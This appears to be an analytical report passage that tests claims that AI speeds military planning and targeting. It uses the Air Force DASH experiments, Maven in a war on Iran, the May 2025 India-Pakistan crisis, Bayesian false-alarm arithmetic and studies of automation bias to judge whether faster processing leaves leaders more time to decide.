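DASH 2, in July 2025, tested the choice of weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude, who helped run it, told reporters that staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold gain, measured in plans per minute. For a commander waiting for a set of options, the gain is 120-fold, from 16 minutes to eight seconds. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave a much lower figure. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes him as saying that machines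 made recommendations 16 times faster. He may have been averaging over several tools, but the published accounts do not explain the difference.

The official release, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), confirms that the machines took less than ten seconds. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) It also credits them with 30 times as many options as people produced, although the machines' ten plans were only about three times as many as the people's three. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. This figure reflects computing power more than useful choice, because no commander could consider that many options for each problem.

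In its release, the department rated the software's accuracy as on par with people's, but General Claude said the AI's plans were not necessarily workable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said one kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Both descriptions can be true if people's plans often fail too. According to the release, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent in one case.

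A person has to review each plan because some errors, such as choosing an infrared weapon for cloudy weather, are easy to miss without checking the forecast. If an officer needs one minute per plan, ten plans take eight seconds to write and ten minutes to check. The whole step then falls from 16 minutes to just over ten, which makes it about 1.6 times faster instead of 120 times. The one-minute figure is an assumption, and an officer who checked only the top three plans would finish sooner.

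### The 97 per cent result

The most impressive comparison comes from DASH 3, a sprint held in September 2025, in which six company teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on full courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes per course of action and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute. Ohlund said that the software's recommendations were "up to 90% faster" and that 97 per cent of the best tool's solutions were viable.

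"Up to 90% faster" does not quite match those times, since going from 19 minutes to one is a cut of about 95 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is also a maximum, and the Air Force published no average for all seven teams. It also did not say whether the fastest tool was the one that scored 97 per cent.

The "best in class" figure leaves out the other six results. It compares the winning tool with typical human performance, so the headline would be the same even if every other tool had scored 60 per cent. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

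The scenario also put people at a disadvantage, as Ohlund acknowledged in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The operators were trained mostly for the air war, but some problems fell outside it, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. After reading about 20 pages of briefing material, the operators had an hour for the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they knew. Ohlund said people forgot or misremembered the new material, while the best software retained all of it.

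The winning company had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance to prepare the briefing for its software. The "under one minute" figure presumably excludes that work. In a war, information changes by the hour, and someone would have to keep preparing it.

Weather, which a tool had mishandled in DASH 2, played only a small part in DASH 3 because the simulation could not fully include it. People added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning made-up or irrelevant outputs, but he told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

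Most of these objections would not eliminate the time advantage. Even if staff working on familiar problems needed only a third of the time, about six minutes, software that took one minute would still be six times as fast. The difference in quality is much less certain, because the evidence for it comes from one tool with carefully prepared data and from people doing unfamiliar work.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps. One tool proposed actions against a target, another ranked the weapons, and a third added the supporting forces. The Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator", software that lets tools from rival companies exchange data. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

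Sochia reported a five- or sixfold gain for the whole chain, far below the 120-fold gain for a single step in DASH 2. His figure is one officer's account, and his team had also had a week to practise. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Even so, the whole chain should gain less than a single step if people still do some of the work between the automated steps.

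### Maven's speed in the war on Iran

The 2026 war on Iran was the largest use of Maven in combat so far. The official figures are counts of strikes and targets. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, gave Congress a total of more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days, or about 355 a day (Cooper 2026, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over the same period. Stanley also used that figure and said the operation had used Maven for its strikes, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. He did not say how many of the targets the software had found or how much time it had saved.

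Earlier announcements show roughly how the pace changed. On 5 March, the sixth day, the total was more than 2,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reported that Cooper gave a total of more than 5,500 six days later. The daily averages below are calculated from these rounded totals.

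| Days of the war | Targets struck by the end of the period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–6 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 7–12 | 5,500 | about 580 |
| 13–38 | 13,000 | about 290 |

The strike rate would probably have been steadier if software had set the pace. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes the changes to other causes. On the first day, American forces worked through a target list that Central Command had built long before the war. They then slowed down, probably to save scarce long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. Strikes picked up between days 7 and 10, when damage to Iran's air defences let aircraft fly closer and drop cheaper bombs. The pace then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Staff probably also added targets more slowly, since they had to identify and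 validate each new one and plan the attack. Maven should help most with this work, yet the work still seems to have limited the campaign.

This makes it hard to credit Maven with the first day's thousand targets. The CSIS explainer calls that number a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Cooper made a more modest comparison, saying the scale was nearly double that of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Manson also cautioned that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI. The target list contained at least one serious error, because one of the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab.

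The number of targets struck per day is also a poor measure of the time available for any one decision. At 355 strikes a day, American forces made one about every four minutes. Even if each target took six hours from detection to strike, staff could keep up that rate by working on about 90 targets at once. The daily rate matters in a long bombing campaign, but a commander trying to hit a launcher before it fires needs the time for that single target to be short.

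No official source has published that time for the war on Iran. Cooper said that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", but he named neither the systems nor the work. Sifting data that quickly does not mean a target can be struck in seconds. Al-Monitor (2026) reported a broader claim by a speaker at a Palantir event, that a system could shorten the whole kill chain from hours to seconds. Palantir and the Pentagon declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in the war. Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny.

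The most exact figure comes from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates, rather than from the military or the AI's maker. The centre claimed that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from acquiring the target to completing the strike. *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* (Akita, 2026) reports the claim but gives no method for it. The centre also claimed that, before the strike, US and Israeli forces took about 90 minutes to analyse data that would have occupied 328 analysts for 100 days. Even if these times are right, the 11 minutes cover only the end of a longer operation and do not show how long an ordinary target would take.

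Staff numbers are the best evidence for Maven's efficiency. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. CSET and CSIS both cite this result. Breaking Defense reported that the small team also used a separate image-analysis tool. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and a hundredfold reduction in staff does not mean that the team handled targets a hundred times faster.

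An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. These figures are not a published measurement, and the CSIS explainer gives no method for them. Palantir says Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years, but that growth does not show how much faster targeting has become.

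### Why the whole process speeds up less than its parts

The example below shows why huge gains in single steps can produce a modest gain overall. The times are illustrative, although the 16 minutes for planning matches the human time in DASH 2. The staff work through the steps in order.

| Step | Staff alone (minutes) | With AI (minutes) | Share of total before | Share of total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
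| Detect | 1 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| Fuse reports | 4 | 0.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Plan | 16 | 0.2 | 48% | 1% |
| Consult | 10 | 10 | 30% | 73% |
| Send the order | 2 | 2 | 6% | 15% |
| **Total** | **33** | **13.7** | | |

Fusion becomes eight times as fast and planning 80 times as fast, but the whole process becomes only 2.4 times as fast because consultation still takes ten minutes. Consultation's share of the total time rises from 30 to 73 per cent.

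Computer engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Fusion and planning took 20 of the 33 minutes, so p is 0.61. Their combined time falls to 0.7 minutes, so s is about 29, and the formula gives an overall gain of 2.4-fold. If the software took no time at all, the process would still last 13 minutes and the gain would be 2.5-fold. Better software could therefore save at most another 42 seconds, less than cutting one minute from the consultation would save.

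Checking the software's plan reduces the gain further. If an officer spends three minutes reviewing it, the total rises to 16.7 minutes, and the process is only twice as fast as without software.

Running steps in parallel can save as much time as some AI tools. If leaders discuss whether to strike while the staff plan how, the ten-minute consultation fits inside the 16 minutes that planning takes without AI, and the total falls from 33 minutes to 23. Once software plans in 12 seconds, working in parallel saves only those 12 seconds. A network that lets people work at the same time therefore saves the most time at headquarters where planning is still slow.

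Against a mobile launcher, 13.7 minutes may still be too long. One analyst estimates that a North Korean crew can fire a solid-fuel missile in five minutes, and the 13.7 minutes do not include the flight time of the weapon sent to stop it. Without the consultation, the process would take 3.7 minutes, so a commander who wanted to strike before the launch would need approval before anyone had detected the launcher.

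## Does faster processing leave people more time to judge, or less?

Software can write in seconds a plan that staff need a quarter of an hour to draft. A leader gains the difference only if the deadline stays where it was and nobody fills the spare minutes with other work:

change in D = time saved − time by which the deadline moves forward − time that new work takes

American defence officials tend to assume that the last two terms are small, but many analysts of nuclear crises think they are large enough to cancel out the time saved.

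### The case that AI buys time

Suppose a Chinese flotilla will reach Taiwan's waters in an hour, and Taipei wants to settle its response before then. In the previous section's worked example, AI cut the staff's work from 33 minutes to about 14. That would leave leaders about 46 minutes to judge instead of 27. They keep all the time saved because faster staff work doesn't make the ships arrive sooner.

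American officials make this case confidently. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, who argued in 2023 that AI can speed up commanders' decisions and make them better and more accurate. Admiral Cooper said much the same after the war on Iran. Their best evidence is the Air Force's timed experiments, which recorded how quickly people and software produced an answer but not how long commanders then spent thinking about it. Hicks also promised quicker decisions, which is different from promising more time to make them.

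South Korean hopes rest more on accuracy. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, lists a shrinking supply of recruits and North Korea's advancing missiles among the reasons for the military's rapid adoption of AI. Choi thinks better surveillance, target recognition and decision support could strengthen deterrence. *Performance Analysis and Applicability Study of Machine Learning Models* (2026), a Korean engineering paper, looks at air defence crews who must rate the threat from many kinds of projectile at once, which takes a lot of time with existing methods. Fewer false alarms would free time. If officers need three minutes to dismiss each false track and get ten an hour, they spend half of every hour on them, and halving the number would save 15 minutes an hour.

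The most systematic evidence for optimism comes from CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Crises escalate partly because each side is unsure of the other's strength and intentions, so software that reduces this uncertainty should make restraint easier. CSIS ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. CSIS randomly split them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how far the rival had built AI into its forces. The rival's scripted moves grew more violent over three rounds.

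In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly in kind or severity. Both groups tried to slow the crisis down, mainly through diplomacy and extra surveillance. If real leaders behave like these players, they would use any time saved to think.

The games did not test whether the players' own software would give them that minute. With about 15 players in a group, only a very large difference would have shown up reliably. But in the last round, after the rival had bombed airfields, ports and early-warning radars, players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities hit back significantly harder, though still without nuclear weapons.

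### Where the saved minutes go

Faster processing can still leave people less time to judge, because the opponent speeds up too. South Korea's original Kill Chain plan allowed 30 minutes to destroy a launcher that needed up to 40 to prepare its missile, which left up to ten minutes to spare. If software cut the 30 minutes to 14 but a crew could fire a solid-fuel missile in five, the South would be nine minutes short. Its leaders would have lost up to 19 minutes even though their staff worked twice as fast. The new fuel causes the loss in this example, but an opponent's software could have the same effect by picking better hiding places or planning a salvo sooner. Yoo (2026), in *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul*, reports that Seoul feels compelled to hurry because other countries' wars have shown how much AI speeds up targeting. Pyongyang has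 presumably noticed this too.

A finished plan also creates pressure to use it. When staff needed 16 minutes to write three options, the general had 16 minutes in which a second radar might report or the launcher might turn back. If the options arrive in eight seconds, a general who still wants 15 minutes has to ask for them and explain why. Some strategists see that pressure as an advantage. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) writes that such software lets a military commit faster in ways that limit an adversary's responses and "compress opportunities for political intervention". Annett would keep a person in direct control of decisions that could escalate a war.

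That boundary is hard to maintain if one network serves every kind of decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the fourth of five priorities in the US strategy for Joint All Domain Command and Control is to bring in nuclear command, control and communications. Officers who have learned to act on the first option on the screen in a tank battle may carry that habit into nuclear decisions.

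Better surveillance can give a leader more time to decide, but on much weaker evidence. Radar can track a missile only once it is in flight, while software might report a launcher leaving its shed an hour earlier. At that point, the launcher could be heading for an exercise, a repair shop or a firing position. If the plan is to hit launchers before they fire, the leader also has to decide while the launcher is still in view. South Korea intends to use its new speed for such strikes, under a plan called the Kill Chain. The Korea Times (2023) quoted an official who said that a networked "Kill Web", in which commanders can keep adjusting a mission, would carry out the Kill Chain "more effectively".

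More sensors and faster software give people more to judge. Suppose a team of analysts checks 100 images an hour and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of them, or ten an hour. New software raises false alarms on only 1 per cent of images but checks 2,000 an hour, so it raises 20. The officer who checks these alarms now has three minutes for each instead of six.

*From Target Detection to Strike with Zero Delay* (Lee, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck about 1,000 Iranian facilities a day early in the war on Iran, although American totals suggest that this pace lasted only one day. A single official approving 1,000 strikes a day would have about 86 seconds for each, even working around the clock. An army can appoint more officials to approve strikes, but decisions that only the president may take would still have to wait in a queue.

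AI does not speed up consultation among allies, which in the worked example already took most of the time once software had done the planning. It may lengthen consultation, because allies can disagree about what their software has found. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, reports that NATO officials at Sigonella, an air station in Sicily, acknowledged that member states set different confidence thresholds for their AI systems. If Seoul treated a vehicle as a launcher when its software was 70 per cent sure, and Washington only at 90 per cent, a vehicle rated at 80 per cent would be a target for Seoul but not for Washington. The two would have to resolve that disagreement before they could discuss whether to strike.

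Finally, the network itself is a target. In the CSIS games, players who knew about the rival's AI preferred to attack the parts of the rival's network that process data and support decisions, partly to slow it down. Other players worried that cutting communications would leave the rival's software giving advice based on old information. Such an attack can delay the victim by more time than the software saved, because a headquarters that has replaced 2,000 people with 20 cannot go back to doing the work by hand.

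### Warning that outruns understanding

In an RSIS commentary on warning, Dennis Phua doubts that faster detection brings faster understanding. His objection would hold even if the software never made a mistake. If only one in every 1,000 launcher departures from the sheds is for an attack, then even when a system detects every departure, the chance that any one of them is an attack is still one in a thousand.

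Leaders may act before they understand a situation, because acting takes less confidence, and their precautions then change the situation they are trying to understand. Suppose software reports that China is loading ships, and Taiwan disperses its fighters as a precaution. China sees the fighters move and puts its air defences on alert, which Taiwan's software also reports. Both reports are correct, but Taiwan's leaders still do not know whether China ever meant to attack.

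Phua cites two episodes as evidence that time to reassess matters. In 1983 Soviet warning systems indicated a possible missile attack, and in 1995 Russian leaders had to work out whether a scientific rocket launched from Norway was a threat. Neither warning led to a counterattack. Phua accepts that older technology produced both scares, that they do not show AI will cause new ones, and that delay can be dangerous too. Phua gives no case in which faster warning pushed a government into a visible response it would otherwise have avoided.

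Chivvis and Kavanagh found that an AI assistant can also slow decisions when people stop to question its advice. In 2024 they described a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, where technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and predict the consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room.

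The adversary's AI also slowed the experts. When the organisers added intelligence that China had taken people out of part of its decision-making, the experts could no longer tell whether a Chinese move reflected a leader's intention or a machine's output. The organisers also considered a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest. Officials would have to check it while an angry public demanded action, and they might prove it false too late to calm anyone.

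In the formula, this is new work that reduces the time left to decide. Whether that matters depends on the crisis. A blockade lasts for days or weeks, and Chivvis and Kavanagh think a slower discussion could be worth having if the software challenges the group's assumptions, though the United States could also lose the initiative. The finding comes from one conversation about an imaginary system, with no timings. Officials who had used such tools for years would probably ask fewer questions and save time, but automation bias could then become the bigger problem.

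### What happened between India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025 at distances similar to those in Korea and the Taiwan Strait. India's BrahMos cruise missile flies at about Mach 2.8, according to FAS's *Flying Under The Radar*, so it covers 300 kilometres in five to six minutes.

The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attackers, and Pakistan denied it. Most of the times below come from the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) and from McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*. The 23-minute figure comes from the Indian government's press office, PIB. The figure of 30 to 45 seconds comes from Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, quoted by NDTV.

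| Event | Time it took |
|---|---|
| From the Pahalgam attack to India's first strikes on 7 May | 15 days |
| India's first strikes | 23 minutes |
| From those strikes to the first wave of Pakistani drones that India reported | Less than a day |
| From the US vice-president's worried call to India's prime minister to India's strike on Nur Khan air base | About 5 hours |
| For Pakistan to judge whether the missile flying at Nur Khan was nuclear | 30 to 45 seconds |
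| From Pakistan's first hotline call on 10 May to agreement on a ceasefire | 6 hours 15 minutes |

Political leaders worked over hours and days, and only radar operators worked in seconds. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* describes the figure of 30 to 45 seconds as unverified, but it is physically plausible. Because of the Earth's curve, a radar ten metres above flat ground can detect a missile flying at 15 metres only within about 29 kilometres. At Mach 2.8 the missile covers that distance in about 30 seconds. Pakistan would have had minutes if it had tracked the missile from higher up or from launch. An airborne radar would therefore have added much more time than faster software on the ground, but no radar could have identified the warhead.

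The Indian Army says it made heavy use of AI in the campaign India calls Operation Sindoor. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni told reporters that 23 software applications together gave commanders a full picture of the battlefield, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. One model used 26 years of data on Pakistani movements, plus live reports, to predict where along the border a gun or missile unit would be, and Sahni put its accuracy at 94 per cent. Another model forecast the wind for artillery crews 48 hours ahead. Sahni said the tools shortened the targeting cycle and that a person stayed in control.

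Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), covering the same briefing, says that the army used the tools to make decisions faster. Neither account compares decision times with and without the tools. The 94 per cent figure could mean that 94 per cent of the predicted positions held a real unit, or that the model found 94 per cent of the units there, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The tools Sahni described mostly help artillery find targets near the border, and his account does not show that AI sped up the decision to strike air bases deep inside Pakistan.

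The evidence on drones is better. According to Indian press reports, Pakistan sent large numbers of cheap drones to clutter Indian radars and probe air defences. India sent drones against Pakistani air defence radars on 8 and 9 May and said that it had disabled one in Lahore. Pakistan admitted partial damage to equipment. Losing a radar shortens the warning of the next attack, so in this case at least, India's attack on Pakistan's network probably reduced the time Pakistan had to decide, although the drones did not need AI to do this.

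Some writers go further and claim that AI sped up the crisis. Afzal (2026), in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia*, writes that rapid detection sped up alerts and left less time for deliberation in at least one phase, but does not say which phase, which system or by how much. In The Korea Times, Malik writes that AI-enabled strikes and drones outpaced the political mechanisms meant to contain them, and warns that Korea has even less margin for error. The timings do not strongly support Malik's claim, because politicians stopped the fighting about half a day after the heaviest exchange.

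McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from India and Pakistan and concluded that the escalation was mostly deliberate. Short decision times were a background danger. In 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in peacetime, and McClafferty thinks that a similar accident in May 2025 could have looked like an attack and brought immediate retaliation.

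Phua's worry about understanding fits the record better than any claim about speed. Pakistan publicly denied sending drones on the night of 7 May, so many Pakistanis saw India's counterattack the next morning as fresh aggression. By the last night, according to the Stimson Center, neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to respond. Faster detection would not have settled that question, because the two countries disagreed about who had started the exchange.

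### Why the fighting stopped

Both governments limited their military action. No piloted aircraft crossed into the other country's airspace, and outside Kashmir the armies did not exchange fire on the ground. The United States also put pressure on both sides. Vice-President JD Vance had said on 8 May that the conflict was "none of our business", but the next day new intelligence alarmed Washington, and Vance phoned Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. The call did not prevent the worst night of the conflict, but it supports the idea that early warning gives people more time, since Washington used the warning to start talking before that night.

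India struck at least 11 sites in the early hours of 10 May, including Nur Khan, which lies just over a mile from the body that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. BusinessWorld reported that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said afterwards that the strike "left us with no option but to retaliate". But India had apparently shot down a Pakistani ballistic missile more than two hours before the Nur Khan strike, so Pakistan may already have been escalating.

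That morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons, and three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting was planned. In between, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, spoke to Pakistan's army chief and apparently persuaded him to seek a ceasefire. Pakistan's first call on the military hotline went unanswered. The two operations chiefs spoke at 1:15 in the afternoon, Indian time, and agreed to stop at 3:30.

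Pakistan accepted the ceasefire before it could have known how much damage its own missiles had done. The Stimson Center suggests that launching them may have been enough for its leaders to feel they had answered India. India judged that more strikes were not worth the losses and the danger, and it still denies that American pressure caused the ceasefire. Malik credits Pakistani restraint and outside mediation, and warns that neither is built into the system. In Korea or the Taiwan Strait, the United States would probably be one of the parties, so it could not easily mediate.

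### When each side is right

India set most of its own deadlines and could have struck a day later with little loss, so faster staff work could only have given its leaders more time or made no difference. The optimists are right about decisions like this, and a blockade of Taiwan would probably allow for many such decisions.

When the opponent sets the deadline, whether faster processing leaves more time to judge depends on what it is compared with. In the Kill Chain example, South Korea is nine minutes short of the time it needs with the software and would be 25 minutes short without it. AI therefore gives leaders 16 more minutes than they would have without it, but still 19 fewer than the original plan gave them. Commanders who ask for AI are usually comparing it with having no AI, while analysts who warn about it are usually comparing it with the original plan. Both can be right, which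 is why neither country in an arms race has much reason to stop.

How leaders use any minutes they gain depends on whether their forces can survive a wait. If Pakistan's leaders had believed that the missile at Nur Khan was the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear command, an earlier alert might have led them to act earlier. Leaders who expect their weapons and communications to survive can use the same alert to recheck the evidence.

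Rules can protect some of the saved time, but only if they address the question commanders have to decide. Kreps proposes that armed forces agree on common thresholds, so that a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action while a medium-confidence one would need human review. Allies would then not have to argue over their software. The approach works well for an incoming drone but badly for a launcher on a road, because software can identify the vehicle with 95 per cent confidence without indicating whether its crew will fire.

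Phua would instead have leaders ask whether others can see the response, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments, and whether it closes off later options. Waking a general is not visible to others, can be reversed, creates no commitments, and leaves later options open, so it can happen at machine speed. Others can see fighters being sent to dispersal fields, so a government that had saved 19 minutes of staff work might use ten of them for a second look before the aircraft move.

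## How well do people and AI models judge when they have only minutes?

How much a second look at the evidence helps depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, how often the sensors are wrong, and whether they tend to be wrong at the same time.

### What one more minute buys

Suppose the chance of a missile attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000. A warning satellite detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of nights without one. If it raises an alarm tonight, the chance of an attack is only about 9 per cent, though an attack may seem almost certain.

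Ten million such nights would bring 1,000 attacks, and the satellite would detect 990 of them. On the other 9,999,000 nights it would raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of its 10,989 alarms, or 9 per cent, would therefore be real. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

chance of attack after an alarm = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

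Now suppose that a radar, just as accurate, reports a minute later, and that its errors have nothing to do with the satellite's.

| Reports so far | Nights with an attack | Nights without one | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Satellite alarm | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Satellite alarm, radar alarm | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Satellite alarm, radar detects nothing | 10 | 9,989 | 0.1% |

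A leader who retaliated on the satellite alarm alone would be wrong ten times out of eleven, but one who waited for the radar to confirm it before retaliating would be wrong about once in a hundred. The extra minute usually ends the scare, because the radar detects nothing after 91 alarms in 100. The radar also misses one real attack in a hundred, however, and standing down would then be a mistake. A 9 per cent chance of a real attack is reason enough to wake a battery crew but hardly enough to launch a strike, because a mistaken strike does so much more harm.

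The estimated chance of attack before an alarm matters as much as the sensors. If a confrontation over Taiwan raised the chance of an attack that night to 1 in 100, the same satellite alarm would raise it to 91 per cent. If the radar then detected nothing, the chance would still be 9 per cent, as high as after an unconfirmed alarm in calmer times. No sensor measures the starting figure, which comes from a political judgement about the other side, and leaders who are too afraid of their opponent will believe a false alarm too readily.

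### Two sensors and one model

The jump from 9 to 99 per cent depends on the radar and the satellite making errors independently. That is why American rules for confirming an attack call for two sources that use different physical principles. Sunlight, for example, can cause errors in an infrared satellite but not in a radar.

Data fusion can undo that separation if one AI model interprets both sensors' data. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from their training. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The opening hour of a war in Korea or the Taiwan Strait would be at least as unfamiliar, with decoys, jamming, debris and perhaps missiles never tested in public. A model that misread such a scene might label both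 the satellite's and the radar's data as an attack.

The table below shows how quickly the confirmation weakens as the radar repeats more of the satellite's false alarms. The sensors and the 1 in 10,000 starting chance stay the same throughout.

| Share of the satellite's false alarms that the radar repeats | Chance of attack after both alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
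| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

If the radar repeats one in ten false alarms from the first sensor, two alarms mean no more than an even chance of attack. If it repeats all of them, the extra minute does not help. The officer's screen would show two sensors in agreement in every case. To judge how much this agreement means, the officer would need to know how much of the same software processed both reports, and test engineers would need to have measured how often the two sensors fail together.

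Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of an American missile and then of four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the launches were real. He reported a malfunction because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he distrusted the satellite system, which had only recently entered service. Ground radars showed nothing, although missiles launched so recently would still have been below their horizon. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

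The five launch reports Petrov received came from one system, so a single cause could have produced them all, and the later reports added little to the first. The number of missiles was better evidence, because it did not fit what he expected of a real attack. He was never certain that the alarm was false, and later put the odds at fifty-fifty.

### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Petrov doubted his machine and was right. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily, while algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice even when there is good reason to trust it. Most experiments on both have used small groups of Americans and civilian tasks.

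In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's. Participants learned to identify the aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures without a time limit. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten harder pictures of partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, a "team member" gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the team member was a human analyst or an AI, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was right.

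People switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from an AI, those least familiar with the technology switched in 19 per cent of cases, the moderately familiar in 29 per cent, and the most familiar in 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. Familiarity here mostly meant having heard or read about AI, so officers who know their tools only from briefings may be the ones to worry about.

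Switching was not always a mistake, since about half the advice was right. Many participants also had good reason to want help, because on average they had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers. Those who got all five right later switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none.

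Soldiers may follow wrong AI advice less often than civilians do. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

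Both figures look low partly because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice in 8 per cent of their answers and the public in 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. The cadets also responded more to evidence of the adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often when it had finished its testing as when it had not.

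Kahn and colleagues think military training is a likely explanation but cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public, when AI was more familiar to everyone. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right against the public's 52 per cent, although the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores.

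Cadets and the public showed almost the same algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected right advice in 44 per cent of rounds and the public in 45 per cent. Those figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people judged five easier pictures each and received AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, and the reported total is 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person. Anyone who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected its advice.

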